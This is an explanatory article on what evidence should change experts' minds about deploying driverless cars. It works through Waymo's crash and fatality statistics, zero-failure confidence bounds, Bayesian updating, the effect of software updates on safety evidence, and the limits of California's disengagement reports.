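# What evidence changes experts' minds about deploying autonomous systems

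## What experts are asked to believe, and what would count as evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars have one of the longest public records of any such system. Since Google started its self-driving project in 2009, engineers, roboticists, statisticians and regulators have argued, largely in writing, about whether the cars are safe enough for ordinary streets. Many of them said what evidence they wanted to see. Some of that evidence now exists, so we can check whether it changed anyone's mind. The same dispute has since started over AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account.

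### Levels of automation

Arguments about driverless cars use a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels differ in how much the person in the car has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver remains "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of car safety. SAE (2022) likewise tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features." General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both sold to the public, are Level 2 systems.

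At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions while a person sits ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within the system's operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks it is approved for. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere at any time, but nobody has built one.

A higher SAE automation level does not mean a safer car. In *Automated Driving*, SAE describes its levels as "descriptive rather than normative". They record who does the driving, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly. Level 2 has its own dangers because supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers come to trust it too much, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warned in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Level 4 cars get more human help than the word "driverless" suggests. Waymo's cars can call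 on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, considers that somewhat less than Level 4 promised.

### From safety driver to empty seat

California licenses companies in stages. They first test with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and takes over when needed, then with the driver's seat empty, and only then apply to deploy. The state approved a new version of its rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Most cars must now cover 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages, and slow vehicles 10,000, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous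 Vehicles* (2026). The figure for heavy trucks is 500,000. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In California, a permit to test with a safety driver is valid statewide. According to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, a driverless permit covers only a designated area under stated conditions. For example, Nuro may deploy in two counties, in fair weather, at 25 to 35 mph, and Mercedes-Benz may deploy on certain freeways in daytime at up to 40 mph. In the autumn of 2026, the California DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver, including Tesla, which held no other permit. Six had permits to test without a driver, and four had permission to deploy.

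Waymo has gone furthest, and its history supplies most of the dates that matter:

- September 2014: California's first testing rules take effect and require a driver behind the wheel, as PropertyCasualty360 recalled in *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).
- October 2015: Steve Mahan, who is blind, takes what Waymo (2020) counts as the world's first self-driving ride on public roads.
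- April 2018: California's DMV gains the power to permit driverless testing and deployment.
- 2018: Waymo launches a taxi service in Phoenix with a safety driver aboard, according to New Atlas' *Waymo finally opens fully driverless taxi service to public*.
- Summer 2019: a few hundred selected riders, all under non-disclosure agreements, start riding without safety drivers, as Bloomberg News reported in *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020).
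- October 8, 2020: Waymo opens the driverless service to the public in Phoenix. San Francisco follows in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.
- Late 2023: General Motors suspends Cruise, Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car drags a pedestrian. It closes the company in December 2024.
- July 30, 2026: federal regulators clear the way for some robotaxis without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).
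- September 2, 2026: Waymo begins admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brings it to 14 cities by the count of Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
- November 11, 2026: California's DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways. The order becomes public six days later, when Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and others report it.

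By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle).

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that driverless cars "work", or that they don't, could mean at least four different things. Evidence that settles one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

The timing claim is a forecast that the technology will work by some date. Developers have a poor record with such forecasts. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. But whether a forecast comes true depends heavily on what "work" means. "Self-driving car" used to suggest a private car that would go wherever its owner told it to, and now mostly refers to a taxi service in parts of certain cities. A skeptic who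 bet against the private car was right, but that is weak evidence of how often a Waymo crashes.

The average claim holds that the cars crash less per mile, on average, than human drivers do. Testing it requires a count of crashes, a count of miles, and a human benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made this comparison for IIHS and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

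A system can perform well on average and still sometimes behave alarmingly. The failure-mode claim is that the system has no unreasonable ways of failing, roughly those that a competent human driver would avoid or that the public would not tolerate however rare they were. "Unreasonable" is a judgment, so people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. This claim was the central issue in California's freeway ban. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, but the company had already paused freeway rides in May over the same fault, and in June had filed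 a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the "recurring incursions" made driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

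The last claim, the expansion claim, is that the cars will stay safe as the service spreads to new cities, faster roads and worse weather, with many more vehicles on the street at once. Growth can itself cause failures. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo later explained that the confirmation step dated from its early deployment and had been effective in smaller outages. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail together because they share the same flaw. A small fleet in a year without a large outage would have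 shown little sign of the problem.

An expert can consistently accept one of these claims and doubt another. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts the average claim but reserves judgment on the expansion claim. He concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", and in the same statement called the present data system too poor to monitor a large expansion. The system requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues also had to read crash narratives by hand to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. The California DMV rejected the failure-mode claim for freeways but let Waymo's service on surface streets continue.

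### How far evidence should move a belief

Updating means changing one's degree of belief in response to evidence. The standard rule for it comes from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly someone favored a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favor it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

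An engineer might think there is a 20% chance that a new fleet causes only 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, and an 80% chance that it is no better than human drivers, at 2.8. (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported similar rates for Waymo and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*.) Her prior odds that the fleet is safer are 1 to 4. The fleet then drives a million miles without an injury crash. If crashes occur at random at a steady rate, the probability of this result is about 67% for the safer fleet and 6% for a fleet no better than human drivers. The likelihood ratio is about 11, so the odds become 11 to 4 and her belief that the fleet is safer should rise from 20% to 73%.

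With only 50,000 clean miles, the distance in California's rules, the two probabilities would be 98% and 87%. The likelihood ratio would be 1.13, and her belief would rise only to 22%. So meeting the state's mileage thresholds can provide very little evidence about injury rates, which is presumably one reason the DMV also wants a safety case.

These calculations assume that the crash count is reliable. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the million-mile record would look clean however the cars drove, perhaps because the company decided what to count as a crash. The probabilities of a clean record become 77% and 34%, the likelihood ratio drops to about 2.2, and her belief should rise only to 36%. Two people who start from the same belief and read the same press release can honestly reach very different conclusions if only one of them trusts the count.

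The likelihood ratio also depends on which claim is at stake. Three cars that enter a construction closure and hit nothing leave the crash count where it was, so they barely touch the average claim. They weigh heavily against the failure-mode claim, because such an event, months after a recall for exactly that fault, would be very surprising if the fault were gone. (Three cars are not three times the evidence, however. If they ran the same software into the same closure, one would expect them to fail together.)

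Against this yardstick, an expert who meets new evidence may do one of the following:

- Update in proportion. Belief moves about as far as the likelihood ratio warrants, in whichever direction, and a small shift after weak evidence counts.
- Hold a view because the evidence is weak. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the expert can say what is wrong with the evidence and what would be better.
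- Move the standard after it has been met. The expert asked for a certain kind of evidence, got it, and now asks for something else without having budged.

An expert who has good reason to remain unconvinced can look much like one who keeps moving the standard. Dated, public statements help tell them apart because they record what each expert said before the evidence arrived. A new demand may still be fair. Someone who asked for crash rates, got them, and now asks about work zones may have moved on to the failure-mode claim. Conceding the average claim along the way, as Harkey did, is evidence of this. Developers can move a standard too, for example by promising a car for any road and then claiming success with a taxi for parts of Phoenix.

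### Who counts as an expert, and what they stand to gain

The people whose reactions matter most here are safety engineers such as Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, roboticists such as Brooks, crash statisticians such as Teoh, and the regulators who grant and withdraw permits. Their expertise differs. A statistician can judge whether 64 crashes in 50 million miles is fewer than human drivers would have had, but has no special insight into whether a software fix for work zones will keep working.

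They are not all disinterested, either. Kusano and colleagues measured Waymo's safety while working for Waymo. Auto insurers fund IIHS. Brooks made dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them in public every January since. This keeps him honest about the dates, but it also gives him some reason to doubt that a car with remote assistance counts as driverless. A regulator may expect more blame for a death on the road than for a year's delay. A stake is a reason to shrink the likelihood ratio in the arithmetic above, by an amount that depends on how easily the interested party could have biased the result. Outsiders can sometimes check the result. Waymo advertises an 82% cut in injury crashes across its rider-only miles. IIHS read the crash reports itself and found an 81% cut over an earlier, shorter period, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

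## Statistical theory: how much failure-free operation justifies confidence

The engineer in the earlier example had only two crash rates to choose between, but in practice a new fleet's true rate could be almost anything. A regulator wants to know how high that rate could still be after a given number of failure-free miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence.

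### The zero-failure rule

Suppose failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ per mile. Over n miles the fleet should have λn of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

P(no failures) = exp(−λn)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is exp(−λn), which falls as λ rises. The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is only 5%. Setting exp(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

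"95% confidence" means that a fleet whose true failure rate lies above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular fleet has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible its safety was beforehand.

The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Correlated failures, like those in the San Francisco power cut, violate the second assumption, so a fleet's failure-free miles may be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent miles.

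The best-known version of this calculation is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that 275 million failure-free miles would be needed for confidence that autonomous cars are no deadlier. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

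That figure was a minimum, because it assumed that nobody died. Measuring a death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, since random counts vary by roughly their square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would have to find other methods. They also pointed out that as the cars improve, failures become rarer, which makes the cars' safety harder to measure.

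A few days after the report came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) posted *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* to a system safety mailing list, proposing to count crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. Crashes are so common that about a million miles of driving would be enough. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and with the same frequency.

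Bishop's shortcut requires fewer miles, but it also assumes that the share of crashes that are fatal stays about the same, which may not be true. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology center, suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than equivalent crashes in private cars because fewer passengers will wear seat belts. Zipper (2026) reports Liu's view in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and it remains a hypothesis.

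RAND's arithmetic has held up well, but its assumptions about the fleet are out of date. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* repeated the calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and found that at five to seven miles a ride, 300 million miles would take between 16 and 23 years. By mid-2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to reach 300 million in under a year and a half. But RAND's main point was that nobody could collect this evidence before putting the cars into service, and nobody did, since Waymo gathered most of its miles while running a taxi business.

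### When the record is no longer clean

Koopman's calculation required zero deaths, and Waymo's cars have since been in fatal crashes. The zero-failure rule extends to this case. If a fleet has had k failures, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would have had only a 5% chance. For two failures, writing μ for the expected number λn, the equation is

exp(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

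and the solution is μ = 6.30. The same method gives the other rows below. The last column uses the current US rate, which Zipper puts at about one death per 80 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | μ | Miles to show at most 1 per 100 million | Miles to show at most 1 per 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 million | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 million | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 million | 504 million |
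| 3 | 7.75 | 775 million | 620 million |
| 4 | 9.15 | 915 million | 732 million |

Each further fatal crash therefore costs a fleet somewhere around 150 million miles of proof, whoever caused it.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of federal crash files and police accounts, found three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026. In San Francisco on January 19, 2025, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in a multi-car collision, according to NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, a motorcycle struck the left rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. In Dallas on August 7, 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph by the time he hit its side. Police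 said nobody was at fault in the Dallas crash, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), but Reyes treats causation in all three crashes as unproven, partly because several of the details come from Waymo's own filings.

The count may have risen since. On November 16, 2026, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that this person was driving a speeding car that hit one of the robotaxis while both robotaxis were stopped. If the driver dies, Waymo's total will rise to four, although its cars could hardly have avoided the crash.

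Matthew Raifman, a traffic-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by its fatal crashes. Zipper's article reported two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, which is worse than the national rate of one per 80 million. Raifman called this kind of figure "the most accurate measure of safety that we have", though he agreed that Waymo had driven too little for a clear conclusion.

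Repeating the division at later dates shows how much too limited the data were. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the 127 million miles ran through September 2025, so that count stopped about two weeks after the second death. The table gives rates per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval that leaves 2.5% on each side. The August mileage is an estimate from Waymo's weekly pace.

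| Through | Rider-only miles | Fatal crashes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | 2 | 1.57 | 0.19 to 5.7 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 2 | 1.17 | 0.14 to 4.2 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| August 2026 | about 307 million | 3 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 2.9 |

The national rate is 1.25 on this scale. By the end of December, with no change in the cars' behavior, the same calculation put Waymo slightly ahead of human drivers, and by June well ahead. All four intervals include the national rate, along with rates several times lower and at least twice as high. A fleet with exactly the national rate would have two or more fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles almost half the time. The latest count, three in about 307 million miles, is only 1.2 times as probable if Waymo matches the national rate as it is if Waymo's rate is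 half that, and a likelihood ratio that small should change hardly anyone's mind.

The benchmark is also unreliable. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars. When one of the two is a Waymo, Raifman's division counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone, which makes the company look worse than it is. Including the Dallas crash has the same effect, because Waymo's published mileage covers five metropolitan areas but not Dallas. Other differences make Waymo look safer than it is. Liu notes that its cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, where crashes are less often fatal. Koopman adds that around half of its California mileage is driven empty, with no passenger who could be hurt.

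If only deaths that a Waymo caused are counted, the number may be zero, based on the accounts so far. The zero-failure rule would then put the upper bound just under one death per 100 million miles, which is below the national rate. The result would be stronger if someone had chosen that counting rule before the crashes happened, and if the human figure also left out deaths that no driver caused.

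Waymo does not claim a result on deaths alone. Its data page pools them with serious injuries, and Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that the mileage is still too small for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. The distance needed depends on how safe the cars really are. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below the national rate, a fleet starting from zero miles would have about an 87% chance of demonstrating a lower rate by 504 million miles. If it were only 20% below, demonstrating this would take billions of miles.

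### Why nobody can test for extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s, sales talk for Airbus's fly-by-wire controls, in which computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces, cited a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. That figure was a requirement, and the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood asked how it had come to be stated as a fact.

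In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight means one failure per 10 billion hours on average, so a single copy of the system would take more than a million years to show its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate from.

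Butler and Finelli then ruled out two apparent ways around the problem. The first was to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running.

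The other idea is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in 10 billion. But testing cannot establish independence either, because joint failures would be as rare as the failures the engineers set out to measure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). To illustrate the problem, suppose an observer has no idea of a system's failure rate, treats every rate as equally likely, and sees the system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is the average of exp(−2λt) over all failure rates λ, divided by the average of exp(−λt), which is exactly one half. Ten years without a failure therefore give the system only a 50% chance of lasting another ten.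 An observer who wants more confidence than that needs some other reason to trust the system.

Cars are a slightly easier case. At 25 mph, one death per 80 million miles is one per 3.2 million hours, or about 3 in 10 million per hour. Butler and Finelli set the threshold for "ultrareliability" at 1 in 10 million per hour, so a large fleet can hope to show from its miles that it is as safe as human drivers. A developer who promises a car a hundred times safer has the same problem as aircraft engineers, because about 3 deaths per billion hours is too low a rate to demonstrate by driving.

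### Giving credit for engineering

Engineers usually have reasons besides road miles to trust a system, because they know how they built it and what they checked. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with road miles, but the standard method requires a complete prior, meaning a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can honestly supply. When there are few or no failures, the result can depend heavily on details of the prior that someone made up for convenience.

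*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The method requires only a statement that an engineer could defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than a human driver's." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favorable to the car. After a clean record, that prior places the remaining 10% of belief at a death rate just above the acceptable limit, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

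The odds rule from the previous section gives the required mileage. Starting confidence of 90% is prior odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target is odds of 19 to 1, so the required likelihood ratio is about 2.1. Reaching it takes 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An engineer who starts with 10% confidence needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The obvious objection is that the saving comes entirely from the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that does little more than bring the car to a safe stop. It would use no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. Simulation and the history of similar systems could add to that confidence. They concede that how to justify beliefs this strong still needs research. This seems the right question to argue about, since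 a regulator can at least inspect a backup system and ask why anyone trusts it.

A single death can also undo the advantage of strong prior confidence, because somebody who was 90% sure of a nearly perfect car should find even one death astonishing. With one fatality in the formula, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to almost 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million that the ordinary Poisson bound requires at the same human rate. Part of this increase arises because the method assumes the worst, including the possibility that the person expected virtually no deaths. The method also counts deaths in which the car was a bystander, so applying it to Waymo's three crashes would first require deciding which were failures of the car.

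### Resetting the odometer

All these calculations treat a fleet as one unchanging system, but driverless cars keep changing. A federal crash report filed in February 2026 and reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the Waymo's software as "Version 10" of its fifth generation. Another that Platform Aeronaut reproduced, filed in May, lists "Version 11". The version numbers do not show how much changed, but a new version can bring new faults. Koopman told Zipper that "next Tuesday" a bad update could turn the cars into a "death machine". He proposed that companies "reset the odometer" on their incident data after each major update.

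Victor answered that every major update goes through simulation, road testing and a readiness review. Even so, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be the cause. Waymo did not directly address that possibility.

Taken literally, Koopman's proposal would make it impossible to show from death rates that any version is safe. If a version lasts three months, Waymo's fleet drives about 52 million miles on it. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than four times the national rate. Injury crashes, though, are common enough that a few weeks of driving can provide substantial evidence about a new version. Never resetting the mileage count is no better, because it credits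 today's software with miles that earlier versions drove.

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to count some of the evidence from an old version toward a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence, and engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million failure-free miles to make up for the 1% doubt. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The old version needed fewer because it started with strong evidence about its design, whereas the new version has only an uncertain comparison with the old one.

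More miles on the old version can raise confidence in the new one only so far. In the 80% case, confidence in the new version would never pass 78%, even if the old one ran forever without a death. A spotless record is equally consistent with both versions being excellent and with the old one being excellent and the new one worse. A record of past updates would help, showing how many made the cars worse and whether the company's checks caught them before release.

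### The ceiling on updating

The trouble with updates is one case of a general limit. Let e be the probability that a safety comparison is broken, in the sense that it would come out favorable however the cars drove. The company might be missing crashes, the human benchmark might come from harder roads, or the software might have changed since the count. Let a be the chance of the favorable result from a working comparison if the cars are safe, and b the chance if they are not. Then

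likelihood ratio = [(1 − e)a + e] / [(1 − e)b + e]

The top of this fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least e, so the fraction is at most 1/e, however many miles are driven.

With a 5% chance of a broken comparison, evidence that would otherwise carry a ratio of 10 carries about 7. A ratio of 100 shrinks to 17 and a ratio of 1,000 to just under 20, where it stays. The engineer who began with 20% belief in a safer fleet could reach 83% and no more. At the 30% doubt of the earlier example she could not even get to 50%, while at 1% she could reach 96%. (If a broken comparison would look favorable only half the time, the ceiling doubles.)

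The weight of an unfavorable result has no such ceiling. If a broken comparison always favors the cars, an unfavorable result can come only from a working one, so e drops out of the calculation. An expert who discounts a company's good figures but takes its bad ones at full strength may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

For deaths, the likelihood ratio of 1.2 is far below the ceiling, so the ceiling hardly matters yet and Waymo needs more miles. For injury crashes, the gap between Waymo and the human benchmark is far too large for chance to explain, and almost all the remaining doubt comes from e. An audit could therefore add much more to the evidence than another 100 million miles, which would add little.

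A second comparison can raise the ceiling on the ratio if it would break for different reasons. Two comparisons that each have an independent 5% chance of being broken allow a combined ratio of up to 400. But independence is as hard to get here as it was for Butler and Finelli's paired programs. IIHS used Waymo's mileage, so if there were a 1% chance that the mileage is badly wrong, the two studies together could not push the ratio past 100, however carefully IIHS read the crash reports.

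## Disengagement counts and other measures of human intervention

Fatal crashes are too rare to reveal much about a test fleet, so for years regulators, journalists and the companies themselves tracked disengagements, which are far more common. A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to human driving during a test, made by the system or by the safety driver. Some test cars disengage every few thousand miles and others every few hundred yards, so a year of testing is usually enough to calculate a rate, though working out what that rate measures is much harder.

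### What California made companies report

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing driverless cars to report their disengagements every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as any switch out of self-driving that followed a detected fault in the technology, or that happened because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, who or what had started it, and its cause in plain language. The company also had to report each car's monthly test mileage. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

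The reports covered only testing on California's public roads. A company that moved cars to a deployment permit, which lets it serve the public, no longer had to report those cars' disengagements, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

Headlines usually gave test miles per disengagement, where higher is supposedly better. The table shows this figure for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, based on the companies' own filings. Automotive Fleet, The Robot Report, Claims Journal (2018), techyes, thevergetoday and Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported most of the numbers, and the last two rows come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

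| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | about 55 | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | 160 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | about 2,000 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 12,221 | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | about 41,700 | – |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | about 96,000 | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | no disengagements reported | 177,602 |
| 2024 | lower than in 2025 | – | lower than in 2025 |
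| 2025 | 19,234 | company closed | 60,682 |

### Waymo's figure fell as its service grew

Waymo's miles per disengagement peaked in 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The figure fell by almost three quarters in 2021, and in 2025 it was still more than a third below the peak. Chance may explain part of the gap between 2020 and 2025, because Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, so few that the true figure for that year could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. But the drop in 2021, when Waymo had 292 disengagements, was too large to be due to chance.

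Over the same years, Waymo's driverless service expanded from a few Phoenix suburbs to several large cities. By September 2025, its taxis were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month in California, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. The state's disengagement report for all of 2025 covered 3.3 million miles, so its best-known measure of driverless cars left out most driverless miles.

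Waymo blamed the 2021 drop on the introduction of a new vehicle, techyes reported. The market research firm IDTechEx attributed it to a shift of testing into San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Under either explanation, the drop would be weak evidence that Waymo's driving had got worse.

A company's reported miles per disengagement can fall even when its cars improve everywhere. Suppose its cars go 40,000 miles per disengagement in the suburbs and 5,000 in the city center, and it tests only in the suburbs. It then improves the cars so that they go 50% farther between disengagements in both places, starts a driverless service in the suburbs and moves all its test drivers to the city center. Its reported figure drops from 40,000 to 7,500.

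The comparison with Cruise gives a stronger reason to doubt disengagement counts. In 2022 Cruise drove more than five times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's permits. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that Cruise filed no disengagements for that reporting year, on about 2.6 million test miles. Anyone ranking companies by disengagements would therefore have put Cruise first just before it lost its permits, although one terrible incident does not prove that its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's on average.

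### Why the number misleads

Much of the trouble with disengagement counts comes from companies' discretion over what to count. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist looks too close, and a simulation later suggests that the car would have stopped anyway. Companies differ on whether they would report this. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, by the commentator Brad Templeton, explains that Waymo ran such simulations and disregarded the takeovers where nothing bad would have happened. Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, but it made the published figure depend on Waymo's simulator as well as its cars. Waymo had separately reported a figure for Chandler, Arizona, of about 130,000 miles between disengagements that would have ended in contact, over four times its best California figure. Templeton suspected that the two figures measured different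 things.

The written explanations seldom helped outsiders check those choices. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 entries filed for 2023, because companies reused their own templates. Ward also cites an earlier attempt to build virtual test scenarios from the filings, which ran into the same repetition and often failed to reconstruct what had happened.

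Pooling every company's filings also lets a few companies dominate the data. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) analyzes data mostly from 2019 to 2022, in which Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz account for 61% of all disengagements. Waymo accounts for under 3%, so readers can learn very little about Waymo from the pooled causes of disengagement.

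Each company also chooses which roads it tests on, and some are harder to drive than others. Claims Journal reported that Waymo nearly halved its California testing in 2017 while expanding in other states. The filings gave only total mileage, so a thousand miles around a quiet office park counted the same as a thousand miles in downtown San Francisco. They recorded whether each disengagement happened on a street or a freeway, but without the mileage for each, nobody could calculate separate rates.

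Test drivers initiated 77% of the disengagements in Kohanpour and colleagues' data, and 191 of Waymo's 212 in 2023. Companies tell these drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, so a large share of the count reflects drivers' doubt. Ward cites a study of early filings that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. We can't tell from that ratio how many of the other 177 were dangerous, because the driver may have prevented a crash by intervening.

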